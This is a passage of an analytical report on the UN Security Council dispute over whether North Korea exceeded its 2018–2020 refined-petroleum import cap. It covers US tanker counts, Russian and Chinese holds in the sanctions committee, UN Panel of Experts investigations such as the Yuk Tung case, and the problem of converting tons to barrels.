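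The same caution applies to how full the ships were. The United States described all three tankers photographed at the buoys as "fully loaded" but did not explain how it knew. A loaded ship does sit visibly deeper in the water than an empty one. If analysts could judge a ship's load from an image, they could have used an observed fill rate instead of the assumed one wherever they had a clear picture. The July table contains no observed fill rates, perhaps because the United States had too few good images or did not want to reveal how much detail its satellites could capture.

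### What a port call cannot reveal

A port call alone doesn't establish that a tanker carried smuggled fuel, but the further evidence at Nampo was fairly strong. Ships that tied up at an unloading buoy had probably come to unload. The United States said that the port's terminals were built to receive refined products and that tankers moored there were used only for refined petroleum.

Nampo accounted for 71 of the 89 calls listed in July. The other 18 were at Najin, Chongjin, Hamhung and Wonsan on the east coast, and none of the four port images in the September paper shows those harbours. The *Sam Ma 2* made seven of these 18 calls, including two at Chongjin and one at Hamhung in April alone. It may have made three trips to meet foreign ships that month, or it may have unloaded one cargo over the three calls, in which case the table would count one delivery as three.

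A tanker calling on the east coast may also have been carrying fuel from another North Korean port, which is not an import and does not count towards the cap. North Korea refines some petroleum itself, and *Updated Estimates of Refined Product Supply and Demand in the DPRK* (von Hippel and Hayes, 2020) tracks these domestic products alongside imports. Leaving out all 18 east-coast calls raises the July break-even fill rate to about 40 per cent, or 32 per cent with declared deliveries included. The American conclusion holds under this fairly strict test, provided that the tankers calling at Nampo were on average at least a third full and the declared fuel had not come in on them.

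The United States could also have undercounted. It reported "at least" 89 and "at least" 148 arrivals because it could count only those it had detected. Its July report described the smuggling as far more extensive than public accounts had suggested, according to Bloomberg's *North Korea Breached UN-Imposed Fuel Import Limits, U.S. Says* (2018). Any undetected tankers, or foreign ships that delivered directly but were not on the list, would have added to the real total.

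Von Hippel and Hayes instead estimated how much refined fuel North Korea was using and where it could have come from. They concluded that supplies in 2018 were well above the reported amounts, which supports the view that a good deal of fuel was entering undeclared. Their work is weaker support for a particular number of barrels, because estimates of fuel use in such a closed country also depend on many assumptions.

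The tables give the least information about where the fuel came from, with no column for the supplying ship, the seller or the country of origin. The Reuters account on Marine Link mentions only one Russian-flagged and one Belize-flagged vessel in connection with the July papers. In September Haley accused Russia of helping the smugglers, but The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Accuses Russia of Trading with North Korea* (2018) noted that she did not specify how many of the 148 deliveries involved Russian ships. Even a storyboard identifies only the ship that handed over the fuel. The *Shang Yuan Bao*'s Panamanian flag, for example, does not mean that anyone in Panama had sold its cargo.

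The United States would have needed this information to show who was responsible, but not to show that North Korea had exceeded the cap. It had not identified a supplier for most of the deliveries.

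## How did Russia and China block the request, and what reasons did they give?

Russia blocked the request by asking for more time. Under the Committee's rules, any member can suspend a proposed decision for up to six months, which in this case ran past the end of the year the cap covered. Russia argued that the American figures were only estimates, and later that the Panel should investigate before the Committee cut off a country's lawful fuel. China asked for more facts and said little else about the tankers. These doubts were reasonable in July, when the lowest American total barely passed the cap. They are harder to accept as the whole explanation in late September, because the American figures exceeded the cap by much more by then and Russia's answer had not changed.

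### How one member can stop a decision

The Committee can decide in writing, without a meeting. The *Fact Sheet on the 1718 Democratic People’s Republic of Korea Sanctions Committee* (2018), by the research organisation Security Council Report, describes the "no-objection procedure" for doing so. Members have five working days to respond to a proposal, or fewer in urgent cases, though usually at least two. If nobody objects in time, the proposal passes.

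A member that does not want the request to pass can object or place a hold. The difference is clearest in the later rules of another body, the Council's sanctions committee for Haiti (UN Security Council, 2023), where an objection is a refusal and a hold is a request for more time from a member that has not objected. Russia and China likewise told the Council that they needed more time to examine the American allegations, so formally neither had rejected the claim that North Korea was over the cap.

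A hold normally lasts no more than six months, but the member that placed it can ask for up to three more on the grounds of "extraordinary circumstances". Security Council Report mentions no such test for the first six months, so a member apparently does not have to justify its initial hold. The member can lift the hold at any time. If it still opposes the request when the hold expires, it can object outright, and the Committee will lack the consensus it needs.

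The chair has few means of breaking a deadlock. According to Talmon and Dickmann-Peña, the guidelines allow the chair to hold further consultations and, if members still disagree, to bring the matter to the Council, but they don't require either step. Going to the Council would have achieved little in 2018, because Russia and China could have vetoed a resolution. In September 2018, Poland, one of the Committee's vice-chairs, complained that the guidelines left chairs too little room to act, even on procedure, and that members could easily use them for obstruction.

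### The hold of 19 July

According to VOA News' *Russia, China Delay US Push for Halt of Refined Petroleum* (2018), besides an announcement of the breach and a halt to deliveries, the United States wanted the Committee to urge states to show "enhanced vigilance" against North Korean attempts to obtain fuel, and to prevent ship-to-ship transfers.

The United States submitted its request on Thursday 12 July, and the deadline for objections was noon on Thursday 19 July, five working days later. Russia placed its hold shortly before the deadline. Accounts of China's role differ slightly. A diplomat told the Associated Press that China quickly supported the Russian hold, while AFP's *Russia, China urge delay as US seeks to cut off oil* (2018) attributes the hold to both countries. One country's hold was enough to block the request, so the difference would have mattered only if Russia had lifted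 its own.

The hold blocked the whole request, including the parts Russia had least reason to oppose. Russia had already accepted the ban on ship-to-ship transfers and the listing of ships involved in them, and a reminder to be vigilant did not depend on how many barrels had arrived. A separate notice about the transfers might have passed, but the United States had put it in the same request as the disputed total of barrels.

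The hold could normally last up to six months, and Russia could have lifted it earlier, although the Associated Press reported that it "automatically" delayed action for six months. At full length, it would have expired on 19 January 2019, nearly three weeks after the cap's year had ended. An extension could have taken it to 19 April.

The same problem could arise in any year, because a halt to deliveries under the cap applies only within the calendar year, and a six-month hold placed after 30 June outlasts it. On the most cautious American assumption, North Korea passed 500,000 barrels in the last days of May. Washington would then have had about a month to detect the breach, document it and bring it to a decision before one member could delay the matter into the next year. Even an earlier hold would have used up most of the time in which a halt could have had any effect.

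### What became of the request

The Committee took no action on the request. Its annual report, *Report of the Security Council Committee established pursuant to resolution 1718 (2006)* (UN Security Council, 2018), lists seven informal consultations during the year, none of them between 18 May and 20 August or after 12 September. The members therefore did not meet to discuss the request before the deadline or for a month after the hold, and they held no consultations after the second American submission on 17 September.

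The sanctions committee did take other decisions in those months. It adopted guidelines on exemptions for humanitarian aid on 6 August, and on 16 October it added three more ships to the sanctions list, which the UN Panel of Experts mentions in its account of the illegal fuel transfers. Neither Russia nor China can have objected, so both were evidently still willing to act against individual vessels while refusing to endorse a total for the year's refined petroleum imports.

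The annual report, which the Committee approved, does not mention the American request or explain how the hold ended. It records that on 20 August members discussed a Russian note of 15 August, but does not give the note's subject. The note may have concerned the cap, or the Panel's midterm report, which had reached the Committee on 3 August and was already contentious. The request to stop deliveries for 2018 lost its purpose on 1 January 2019, when a new allowance of 500,000 barrels began.

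Most of what outsiders know about the hold comes from leaks. The diplomats who described it to the Associated Press insisted on anonymity because the exchanges were supposed to be private. Russia could stop the request and did not have to defend its decision in public until the Council met in open session two months later.

### The Russian argument

Russia gave its reasons in stages, and they seem inconsistent at first. In its email of 19 July, quoted by AFP, it asked for more information on "every single case of 'illegal' transfer". That request makes sense only if the tanker deliveries could count towards the cap. In its note of 30 July, Russia relied only on the figures reported to the Committee, which made the tanker deliveries seem irrelevant. But on 21 September it called for a full investigation of them.

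The three statements are consistent if Russia meant that reported figures were the official total until the Panel had established a different one. Undeclared fuel could then count, but only once an impartial body had confirmed it. This position is defensible because it takes smuggling into account without letting one government's estimate decide when everyone else's trade becomes illegal.

In the part of its 21 September letter that the UN Panel of Experts quotes, Russia said the American material was too weak to justify stopping all fuel exports to North Korea for the rest of the year. It wanted the Panel to investigate and reach "corresponding conclusions" first.

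There were good reasons to demand more proof before taking a step as drastic as stopping fuel deliveries. Under the Council's own rule, the fuel was for the livelihood of ordinary North Koreans. If the Committee had stopped deliveries in July because of a mistaken estimate, the country could not have recovered the loss later, since any unused allowance lapses on 31 December. The United States, which made the accusation, was also negotiating with North Korea and wanted to keep up the pressure. The Council had created the Panel so that it would not have to rely on one member's word.

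But waiting wrongly could not be undone either, because nobody can recover fuel that North Korea has already burned. Whether to act on a probable breach therefore depended on which mistake seemed worse. Russia addressed only the risk of stopping lawful trade without sufficient grounds.

Russia's demand for a full investigation had much the same practical effect as the hold, whatever Russia intended by it. The Panel normally reported twice a year. It had delivered its midterm report in August and would deliver its final report to the Committee on 1 February 2019, so unless it produced a special report sooner, its conclusions would arrive a month after 2018 had ended.

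### How much support the doubts had

Other governments discussed the issue at the Council's meeting on 17 September, as recorded verbatim in the UN Security Council's *Non-proliferation/Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2018). Kazakhstan said it was "imperative to ensure full proof and the veracity of all the facts", including statistics. It was speaking of the Panel's work, but the principle supports Russia's demand. Côte d'Ivoire wanted all Council members to agree on how to calculate how much refined oil North Korea was allowed to import, and regarded the lack of agreement as an obstacle to enforcing the cap.

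Britain supported the American assessment but said only that North Korea had "likely" breached the cap. No other Security Council member said explicitly in its main speech that there had been a breach, although several complained about ship-to-ship transfers. France, Sweden and the Netherlands were firm about enforcing sanctions but did not adopt the American total. Japan, which attended as a guest, shared the American view that North Korea had breached the cap, according to its Permanent Mission to the UN.

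Members had other concerns, chiefly the dispute over the Panel's midterm report, and were not voting on the evidence. Still, fewer of them explicitly supported the American claim than one would expect if Russian and Chinese bad faith had been the only obstacle.

### What China said

In a brief reply on 19 July, China asked the United States for "additional factual information to facilitate all states to study and make judgment", according to AFP. Unlike Russia, it did not ask for details of each transfer, and it did not say how much more evidence it would need.

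The Chinese ambassador, Ma Zhaoxu, spoke at length on 17 September but did not discuss the tanker count or the hold. He said China had "consistently and fully fulfilled its international obligations" and regularly reported the crude and refined products it supplied. He added that China would never allow its citizens or companies to break the Council's resolutions and would deal with any that did. He also mentioned the significant cost to China of applying the sanctions.

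This answers the charge that China was hiding its own sales, but it does not address the American complaint that even declared sales had to stop because smuggled fuel had already used up the allowance.

In the same speech, Ma praised North Korea for suspending its nuclear and missile tests and argued that diplomacy was working. He reminded the Council that its resolutions allowed it to reverse sanctions in light of progress on denuclearisation, and said it should consider doing so "at the appropriate time". A complete halt to fuel deliveries would have tightened the sanctions that Ma wanted the Council to consider easing.

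### The American replies

In July, Haley rejected the request for further information. The United States supplied more in September, but it was slow to do so. In its paper of 17 September, it dated its previous report on the tankers to 12 July, so it had apparently sent the Committee no further report on them for two months after the hold. Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, therefore had fairly good grounds for telling the Council that day that he had been waiting two months for evidence about the quota.

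Russia had asked for the full story of "every single case", but the new submission's storyboards covered only three deliveries in detail. In the paper that the UN Panel of Experts reproduced, the United States blamed the continuing deliveries on "the inaction of the 1718 Committee and the objections raised by Russia and China". Russia replied four days later that the submission was still not enough.

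At the Council, Haley spent little time on the standard of proof. She said Russia had prevented the Committee from declaring a breach, and she presented this as part of a long record of obstruction. She said Russia had also blocked proposals to put the tanker *Patriot* and other ships on the sanctions list, and had kept in Moscow a North Korean financial agent it had agreed to sanction. The reason, she said, was that "Russia has been cheating and has now been caught." Euronews reported that when Nebenzia denied the accusations, she answered, "Deny, distract and lie."

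Haley's main example of Russian involvement was the Russian ship *Patriot*, but the case was less clear than she suggested. Nebenzia replied that the Panel's original draft had found no sanctions violation by the ship. The receiving tanker was not flying the North Korean flag, so the ban on ship-to-ship transfers did not clearly apply. Haley argued that the tanker was on the UN list and barred from ports, so the *Patriot* had helped it avoid the port ban. One transfer could show that a Russian ship had supplied smugglers, but not that the year's total had passed 500,000 barrels.

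Two days after the meeting, the Russian foreign ministry again said the accusations about transfers at sea lacked evidence, according to *Moscow Regrets US Attempt to Control UNSC Regarding N Korea Sanctions Issue* (2018), a report by the Russian state agency Sputnik. The ministry was denying that Russia had helped the smugglers, which left open whether smugglers of other nationalities had taken North Korea over the cap.

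### Why the United States might not have shown everything

Haley did not cite secrecy as a reason for withholding evidence, either in her July refusal or in her main September speech. But there were limits on what any government could safely share. Details of how it tracked a particular tanker could reveal what its satellites and other sources could detect, and smugglers who learned them could change their routes or disguises. A file on all 148 deliveries would have shown smugglers much about which voyages the United States had noticed and which it had missed.

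The Committee could not be relied on to keep such a file private. Reporters had obtained the July documents within about a week. In August, Nebenzia complained of "regular leaks" of Committee information and asked the UN Secretariat to investigate, according to Security Council Report's *DPRK/Non-proliferation Briefing* (2018). The UN Panel of Experts called unauthorised disclosures damaging and reported continuing cyberattacks on its own work. Giving the material only to the Panel would have limited how many people saw it, though the Panel's members included a Russian and a Chinese expert as well as an American.

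These limits may explain why the United States could not meet the Russian request in full, but not why it said in July that no more information was needed, or why it waited until September to add the three storyboards, at least one of which showed a transfer made in May. It could have given the ships' estimated loads with a margin of error, or named its conversion rate, without revealing how it had tracked the ships.

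### The quarrel over the Panel

Russia's insistence that the Panel investigate would be more persuasive if Russia had not been holding up the Panel's midterm report at the same time. On 30 August Nebenzia said the report was "on hold because we disagree on certain elements". UN diplomats told RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, that a key Russian objection was to the report's mention of Russian ships in illegal fuel transfers.

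The Panel then accepted some of Russia's amendments before sending the report to the Council on 7 September. Haley said that evidence of Russian violations had disappeared from the public part of the report after Russia threatened to block its release. Nebenzia called it a lie that Russia had removed the section on a Russian company, but said the section was now in a confidential annex, with some added details. By both accounts, material that the Panel had meant to publish was no longer in the public part.

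Nebenzia defended the changes as normal consultation. He said that Russia had answered the Panel's questions and wanted its answers in the text, and that all the experts, including the American, had signed the revised version. That is a fair reason to print a government's reply alongside an accusation, but a weaker reason to move the accusation out of sight. In the same speech he said the Panel's work had been "held hostage to the view of Washington", yet four days later Russia made the Panel's conclusions a condition for any decision on the cap.

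The United States blocked the report's publication with the same kind of procedure Russia had used in July, objecting during the two-day period before the report was due to go to all UN members. Security Council Report notes that such disputes were not new, since Chinese concerns had kept the Panel's final report for 2010–2011 from the public. Washington wanted the original text restored, which is a better reason than wanting findings removed. But its objection meant that in mid-September neither the Committee nor the public had an agreed, published account of the smuggling from the body that Russia said should settle the matter.

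### Doubt, trade or diplomacy?

Protecting lawful oil sales was probably not a large part of Russia and China's motive. They declared about 41,500 tons of refined products for the whole of 2018, and had reported about 14,000 tons by the time of the July request. A halt would therefore have stopped at most some 27,000 tons of sales, or roughly 176,000 to 231,000 barrels depending on the product. The UN Panel of Experts valued one smuggled cargo that year at about $99 a barrel. At that price, the remaining sales were worth between $17 million and $23 million, a small sum for either country. They could have been worth less, because the smuggled cargo may well have been more expensive than openly traded fuel.

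Russia also had a commercial interest in connecting the Trans-Siberian Railway to South Korea through the North, and Haley said this was why it wanted sanctions relief. Nebenzia replied that the sanctions did not cover rail cooperation. The railway could explain why Russia wanted better relations with Pyongyang, but the American request would not have stopped the project. Protecting Russian shipowners is a more plausible motive for the dispute over the Panel's report than for the July hold, because the American table did not name the ships or companies that had supplied the fuel.

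Diplomacy better explains the hold. Nebenzia told the Council that sanctions should be "a tool to engage the country in constructive negotiations" and complained that the United States was blocking even a statement welcoming the talks. China took the same view. According to the United Nations' *Bright Future Awaits If Democratic People’s Republic of Korea Fulfils Promises*, Washington held that relief had to wait for denuclearisation and, at a later meeting, promised North Korea a much better future if it kept its word, while some members questioned sanctions for their own sake. For governments that wanted to reward North Korea's restraint, cutting off its fuel was bad policy even if the tanker count was correct. However, neither country gave this as its reason for the hold. The hold came the day before the US secretary of state was due to meet the Council, but this timing proves little because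 the American submission had set the deadline.

Russia's response to the stronger evidence in September is one test of whether its doubts were sincere. By then, the finding of a breach no longer depended on one or two port calls. If Russia had been concerned chiefly about the arithmetic, it might have acknowledged the change, challenged particular calls on the list or proposed its own estimate of the cargoes. It did none of these things in the statements that became public. Russia could reply that the September submission relied on the same kind of evidence, with assumed cargoes and selected pictures, and that a larger count by the same accuser did not replace an independent check. That is a fair answer about method, but it does not address how far wrong the assumptions would now have had to be for imports to have stayed under the cap.

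Talmon and Dickmann-Peña are less charitable and conclude that the two countries were trying to prevent an export halt. They infer this mainly from the later dispute over how to convert tons into barrels, in which neither country proposed a rate of its own. That conduct makes the suspicion about 2018 more credible, but it is indirect evidence, and Russia gave other reasons for the 2018 hold.

Russia and China probably had real objections to the evidence and were also content with the result of blocking the request. The objections could justify a short delay in July, but they do not easily explain why Russia still refused to change its position in September. Russia's treatment of the Panel suggests it wanted an investigation only on terms it could influence. There is less evidence of China's motives, since it asked for facts in July and spoke mainly about the talks in September.

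## What did the UN's own experts find?

The Panel found large-scale smuggling but did not find that North Korea had exceeded the cap in 2018. In February 2019 it told the Committee that it lacked the evidence to determine whether the cap had been breached. The one large cargo it had traced in detail, transferred in October 2018, came to about 11.5 per cent of the annual cap. Over the next two years the Panel reported estimates that imports were several times the cap, but it attributed them to the governments that had made them.

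### Proof of smuggling, but not of a total

The UN Panel of Experts began its early 2019 report with a summary that seems to support the United States. The Panel described "a massive increase in illegal ship-to-ship transfers" and said these violations made the latest sanctions ineffective by "flouting the caps" on refined products and crude oil. In paragraph 4, however, it wrote that it "lacks the definitive evidence to conclude that the cap has been breached".

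Both statements can be true. Frequent undeclared deliveries, each unlawful in itself, were enough to show that North Korea was ignoring the rule. But the Panel could not show that North Korea had imported more than 500,000 barrels without knowing how much fuel the deliveries contained.

The Panel had used "flouting" in this looser sense before. On 1 February 2018, the UN Panel of Experts (2018) reported that North Korea was "already flouting the most recent resolutions" by exploiting global oil supply chains. Even in the highest American scenario, imports did not pass the cap until weeks later. Still, "flouting the caps" was a careless phrase to put in a summary while governments were arguing over whether North Korea had exceeded one of them.

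The number of transfers is a poor guide to the number of barrels imported. The UN Panel of Experts' early 2019 report gives dates for more than a dozen transfers in 2018, but its accounts of them state a volume only for the one in October. Some transfers may not have been separate imports. On 4 June the North Korean tanker *Chon Ma San* received fuel from the *Myong Ryu 1*, which the report lists as North Korean in the main text but as of unknown nationality in an annex. If the *Myong Ryu 1* was North Korean, the fuel may already have been transferred once at sea, and counting both transfers would count it twice.

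Paragraph 4 did not fully support either side. The Panel did not confirm the United States' estimate or adopt Russia's argument that the reported figures decided the matter. Declared deliveries were well below the cap, so the Panel would have needed no further evidence if it had thought that only those counted. The paragraph's wording implies that smuggled fuel could count if someone proved the amount.

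Seven of the Panel's eight experts signed the report, including Dmitry Kiku of Russia and Jiahu Zong of China. The eighth had started work only four days before the Panel submitted it. An expert's signature does not commit the expert's government, but the Russian and Chinese signatures make it harder to dismiss the findings on smuggling as an American view. Paragraph 4 may be cautious partly because all seven, including Kiku and Zong, had to be willing to sign it. No dissent appears beside that paragraph.

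### How the Panel gathered and tested evidence

Most of the Panel's pictures of ships at sea came from governments. Japan, South Korea, Britain and the United States sent it reports of illegal transfers. The Panel compared these with commercial ship-tracking data from the Automatic Identification System (AIS), through which ships broadcast their positions and their permanent International Maritime Organization (IMO) identity numbers. The Panel also searched company registers and shipping databases, and asked owners, insurers, traders and flag states for contracts, payment records and registration papers.

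By February 2019 the Panel was investigating more than 50 ships and 160 associated companies. Many of those it wrote to did not answer. Sierra Leone ignored several inquiries about the *Xing Ming Yang 888*, and the owner, operator and manager of another tanker, the *New Regent*, did not reply. When a company did not respond, the Panel had a picture of a transfer but no record of the quantity, price or destination.

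Replies could also cast doubt on a vessel's identity. Vanguard, a ship management company in Taiwan, told the Panel that a small vessel photographed on 7 May 2018 was Chinese rather than North Korean. It pointed to two characters on the stern that spelled Zhoushan, a Chinese port. Vanguard was itself under suspicion and had an interest in casting doubt, but someone would still have to check its objection before counting the transfer as proved.

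UN sanctions experts have had common standards since 2006. According to Security Council Report's *Sanctions Implementation* (2007), a working group of the Council had failed for more than five years to agree on how to improve sanctions, largely because of the positions of various permanent members. The group then adopted a report, S/2006/997, that included methodological standards and a reporting format for expert groups. In *Resolution 1732* (2006), the Security Council took note of the report "with interest" and asked its subsidiary bodies to do the same. This gave the standards some authority but did not require anyone to follow them.

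The Panel applied its standard by telling readers when nobody had independently verified a document and when a government had reported a transfer without supplying images. In a separate case involving a shipping start-up, it rejected the chief executive's contradictory information and documents because they did not meet its "evidentiary standards".

The UN Panel of Experts also cleared the *Patriot*, the Russian tanker that Haley had accused. The tanker's tracking signal showed a change in draught (how deep a ship sits in the water) after it met the *Wan Heng 11*, which indicated that it had unloaded cargo. The Panel concluded that the *Wan Heng 11* had violated paragraph 5, but that the *Patriot* had violated neither that paragraph nor the ban on ship-to-ship transfers. It recommended closing this gap by barring listed ships from transfers with any foreign vessel. The finding on the *Patriot*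 favoured Russia, which makes the Panel's criticism of smuggling elsewhere more credible.

### The Yuk Tung and its false identity

The Panel's fullest investigation in the 2019 report was of the tanker *Yuk Tung*. The Committee had put the ship on its sanctions list on 30 March 2018, after the ship transferred fuel to a North Korean tanker in January. The listing barred the ship from ports and required its flag state to deregister it, which made it hard for the ship to buy fuel under its own name.

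From at least 22 May, the *Yuk Tung* broadcast the name *Maika*, a Panamanian flag and an IMO number belonging to another tanker, the *Hika*. The *Hika* was then at anchor off Togo, more than 7,000 miles away. The UN Panel of Experts describes the two tankers as identical sister ships built in the same year, so a buyer or insurer who looked up the number would have found a matching ship.

The crew of the *Yuk Tung*, or someone working for its owner, also removed the letters "YT" from the funnel and painted the false name and number on the stern. The ship carried a registration certificate from Equatorial Guinea, although it had broadcast a Panamanian identity. Equatorial Guinea did not answer when the Panel asked whether the certificate was forged or obtained by deception. The certificate named a Seychelles company as the owner, care of Vanguard. Vanguard said it had helped set up the company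 for a "Mr. Lai", whom it could no longer reach.

The *Hika*'s movements exposed the deception. It left the Gulf of Guinea in July for a scrapyard at Chittagong in Bangladesh. On this last voyage it broadcast the name *Mahika*, which is close to *Maika*, and the Panel was investigating whether the owners of the two ships had colluded. The *Hika* ran aground at the yard on 9 October, ready for breaking. Nineteen days later, a ship using its number was taking on fuel in East Asian waters.

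That transfer took place on 28 October, when the *Yuk Tung* met a tanker called the *Ocean Explorer*. A government reported it to the Panel on 11 November and supplied images. The Panel then traced the sale through a chain of companies:

- Hin Leong, which the Panel called the region's leading oil trader, agreed to supply the fuel to Yuantai Fuel Trading, another Singapore company.
- People claiming to represent Golden Luxury Corporation, a company registered in Belize, had approached Yuantai to buy it.
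- Golden Luxury later supplied papers suggesting that its client was a building materials company in the United Arab Emirates.

Yuantai gave the Panel independently verifiable financial records. Nobody had verified Golden Luxury's papers, and the company did not reply to the Panel. Its stated address appeared to be inside a Taiwanese shipyard.

The cargo was 57,623.491 barrels, worth $5,730,886. Such a precise volume presumably came from the commercial records of the sale. American and Singaporean banks handled the payments without realising what they were for, and neither their checks nor those of the leading British insurer that covered one of the ships found a problem.

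The contract's "free on board" terms made it easier for the seller not to know where the fuel went. As traders used these terms in East Asia, responsibility for the cargo passed to the buyer as it was pumped from one ship to the other. In May the Panel had suggested that Hin Leong require proof of final delivery, but the company had not done so. The Panel still accepted that Hin Leong was an unwitting participant, because the company disclosed its records in full. In December Hin Leong said it had stopped ship-to-ship operations and withdrawn its vessels from the East China Sea.

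### What it would have taken to prove the rest

Even in this case, the Panel's account does not follow the fuel to a North Korean port, which is the step that matters most for the cap. It traces the fuel only as far as the *Yuk Tung*, a listed ship with a record of supplying North Korea. At the American conversion rate, the fuel weighed about 7,500 tons, more than any tanker in the July table could carry. If the *Yuk Tung* passed it on to North Korean tankers, it would have needed several of them, and an American count might already have included their port calls. Adding the cargo to the American total could therefore count the same fuel twice.

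To prove all 89 or 148 deliveries reported by the United States to this standard, the Panel would have needed evidence of each cargo's quantity, origin and arrival. For many deliveries, such records probably didn't exist. Some transfers involved small boats without IMO numbers, under false or painted-out names. Brokers arranged transfers on WeChat, a Chinese messaging app. In at least one case they sent coordinates instead of a ship's name, and the receiving ship was identified by a photograph of the last four digits on a banknote. The *Yuk Tung* deal was unusually easy to trace because large companies had sold the fuel and banks had processed the payments.

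But proving a breach did not require proof of every delivery. The table below shows how many proved imports would have been enough if none of those cargoes included declared fuel. It uses the American conversion rate of 7.7 barrels per ton and the average ship in the July table.

| Declared deliveries | Barrels left under the cap | Cargoes the size of the *Yuk Tung*'s | Average tankers, 90 per cent full | Average tankers, one third full |
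|---|---|---|---|---|
| None counted | 500,000 | 9 | 33 | 88 |
| 14,000 tons, reported by July 2018 | 392,200 | 7 | 26 | 69 |
| 41,459 tons, declared for all of 2018 | 180,800 | 4 | 12 | 32 |

By the end of the year, a dozen proven deliveries by nearly full tankers would have been enough to show a breach. Proving a dozen was difficult, though much less work than documenting 148, and the Panel did not manage it.

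The Panel could also have tested the American estimate by measuring the loads of a representative sample of arriving tankers and calculating a likely range for the total. By September, the tankers needed to be only about a fifth full on average for the American claim to hold, so even a rough sample might have been convincing. The result would still have been an estimate, and the Panel said it lacked "definitive" evidence. Requiring definitive evidence is sensible when accusing a particular ship or company, which could lose its flag and insurance. It is less suited to an annual total, because smugglers can keep the total uncertain by hiding enough of their cargoes.

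### Whether the Panel became more confident

In its midterm report of August 2019, the UN Panel of Experts described the June complaint by the United States and its partners, who calculated that North Korea had exceeded the 2019 cap by 23 April. The Panel also printed the replies from Russia, which called a decision premature, and China, which asked for more evidence. In this discussion, the Panel did not repeat that it lacked definitive evidence itself. A footnote gave the reason for the one-third scenario, which the July 2018 table had not explained. One-third was the smallest cargo likely to make a tanker voyage worthwhile.

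In March 2020, the UN Panel of Experts used stronger wording, writing that imports in 2019 had exceeded the cap "many times over". But it attributed this to American "estimated calculations" and again noted that Russia and China had asked for better evidence. In its midterm report that year, the UN Panel of Experts (2020) wrote that 43 governments had made a similar claim about January to May 2020. The UN Panel of Experts (2021) then relied on one government's imagery, data and calculations to report that shipments in the first nine months of 2020 had exceeded the cap "by several times".

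The Panel had therefore dropped its explicit doubt without adopting any of the totals. News reports often missed the distinction. The Times of Israel's *North Korea flouting nuclear sanctions, UN report says* attributed the claim about early 2020 to the Security Council, which had made no such finding. NK News' *North Korea imported up to eight times its legal fuel limit* credited a UN report in its headline, although the Panel's sentence about the shipments starts "According to a Member State". 38 North's *Takeaways From the UN Panel of Experts Report* (2020) correctly attributed the 2019 estimate to the United States but treated the breach as established.

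The experts' recorded disagreements were about narrower points. In early 2019 one unnamed member objected to publishing a letter from the Panel without the recipient's reply. The coordinator responded that publishing such evidence was standard practice. In March 2020 "a couple of experts" rejected their colleagues' basis for converting declared deliveries from tons into barrels. By then the Panel was signing its cover letters collectively, without individual names, so outsiders could no longer see whether the Russian and Chinese experts had signed a report.

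The evidence improved in 2019 because more foreign tankers sailed straight to North Korea instead of transferring their fuel at sea. One was the *Viet Tin 01*, which left Singapore in early February with papers giving its destination as Ulsan in South Korea. The UN Panel of Experts established that it went to Nampo instead, and Singapore provided details of its cargo of 5,108 barrels. A satellite image showed a ship of similar size at the Nampo oil dock on 26 February. The panel had evidence of an arrival, which it lacked in the *Yuk Tung* investigation, but the cargo was only about 1 per cent of the cap.

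The Panel also noted that petrol and diesel prices in North Korea were broadly stable, which suggested there was no shortage. Stable prices are consistent with heavy smuggling but don't show how much fuel was smuggled, since weak demand or domestic refining could also keep prices steady.

Sierra Leone provided evidence independent of American tanker counts. In December 2019, its maritime administration notified the Committee that five ships under its flag had delivered fuel to North Korea, as the UN Panel of Experts reported the following March. One of them, the *Sen Lin 01*, had called at Nampo at least 15 times between January and July. All the notifications missed the 30-day deadline.

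The case for a breach in 2019 was therefore stronger than it had been in July 2018. The Panel calculated that Russia and China had declared about 408,600 barrels for the year, though the Russian figure ran only to the end of November. That left about 91,400 barrels under the cap. One government estimated that 64 direct deliveries by foreign tankers carried at least 560,000 barrels, even if the ships were only a third full. At that rate, 11 average deliveries would have pushed the total over the cap, without counting any by North Korean tankers. The exact number depends on how the declared tons are converted into barrels, the calculation the two experts disputed.

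## Why could the committee not say how many barrels had been reported?

Russia and China reported their sales in tons, the cap was in barrels, and until 2021 the Committee had no agreed rate for converting one into the other. This mattered most in 2019, when the two countries declared 56,206.92 tons. Depending on the conversion rate, that was anywhere from 72 per cent of the cap, at which no notice was due, to 96 per cent, at which all deliveries had to stop. Declared deliveries alone would not have exceeded the cap of 500,000 barrels in 2018, 2019 or 2020 at any realistic rate. But without a total in barrels, the Committee had no official figure to add smuggled fuel to.

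### Barrels in the rule, tons in the reports

The UN Security Council gave its limit on crude oil in both barrels and tons, at a ratio of about 7.62 barrels per ton, but set the cap on refined products in barrels only. It required suppliers to report how much they supplied but did not specify a unit, and Russia and China reported in tons.

The Committee's website listed each month's deliveries in tons and gave the figure in barrels as "pending", as Takeuchi noted. In July 2019 it showed that China had supplied 5,730 tons and Russia 22,183 tons between January and May, figures relayed in The Korea Times' *China supplies 1,536 tons of refined oil to N. Korea in May* (2019). Without a total in barrels, neither visitors to the site nor the Secretary could tell how much of the year's allowance was left. The Secretary needed that total to issue the notices required at 75, 90 and 95 per cent of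 the cap.

The right rate for converting tons to barrels depends on the product's density. The number of barrels in a ton is 6.29 divided by the density in kilograms per litre. A barrel of petrol weighs roughly 118 kilograms, and a barrel of residual fuel oil, the heavy product left over from refining, weighs about 156.

The United Nations' *Selected Conversion Factors for Crude Oil and Oil Products* gives 8.50 barrels per metric ton for motor petrol, 8.62 for aviation petrol and 7.32 for average crude. Even for crude, the ratio in the resolution is about 4 per cent higher than the UN's statistical average.

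Analysts had noticed a related problem in September 2017, when the Council first capped refined products. The Nautilus Institute's *Impact of UNSC Resolution 2375 on DPRK Oil Imports* pointed out that there is "no such thing" as a barrel of refined product, because each product has its own density and energy content. A barrel of petrol contains less energy than a barrel of diesel, so the amount of energy North Korea can import under a volume cap depends on which fuels it buys. The institute thought this might not matter much in practice, since the country could not quickly change the fuels its vehicles and equipment used. Three months later, the Council lowered the cap but again expressed it only in barrels.

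In a passage from early 2020 that Talmon and Dickmann-Peña quote, the Panel gave possible conversion rates of 6.4 to 8.4 barrels per ton, and an industry "product basket" rate of 8.0 for a mixture. It used the Council's ratio for crude in its own calculation, but warned that nobody had recorded the density of the fuel delivered. The published reports did not name the products either. According to Takeuchi, only the exporting state could therefore give an accurate figure in barrels.

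### One year's deliveries at six rates

The declared total for 2019 shows how much depended on the rate. The table applies six rates to the same 56,206.92 tons.

| Barrels per ton | Where the rate comes from | Barrels | Share of the cap | Highest notice due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4 | Residual fuel oil | 359,724 | 71.9% | None |
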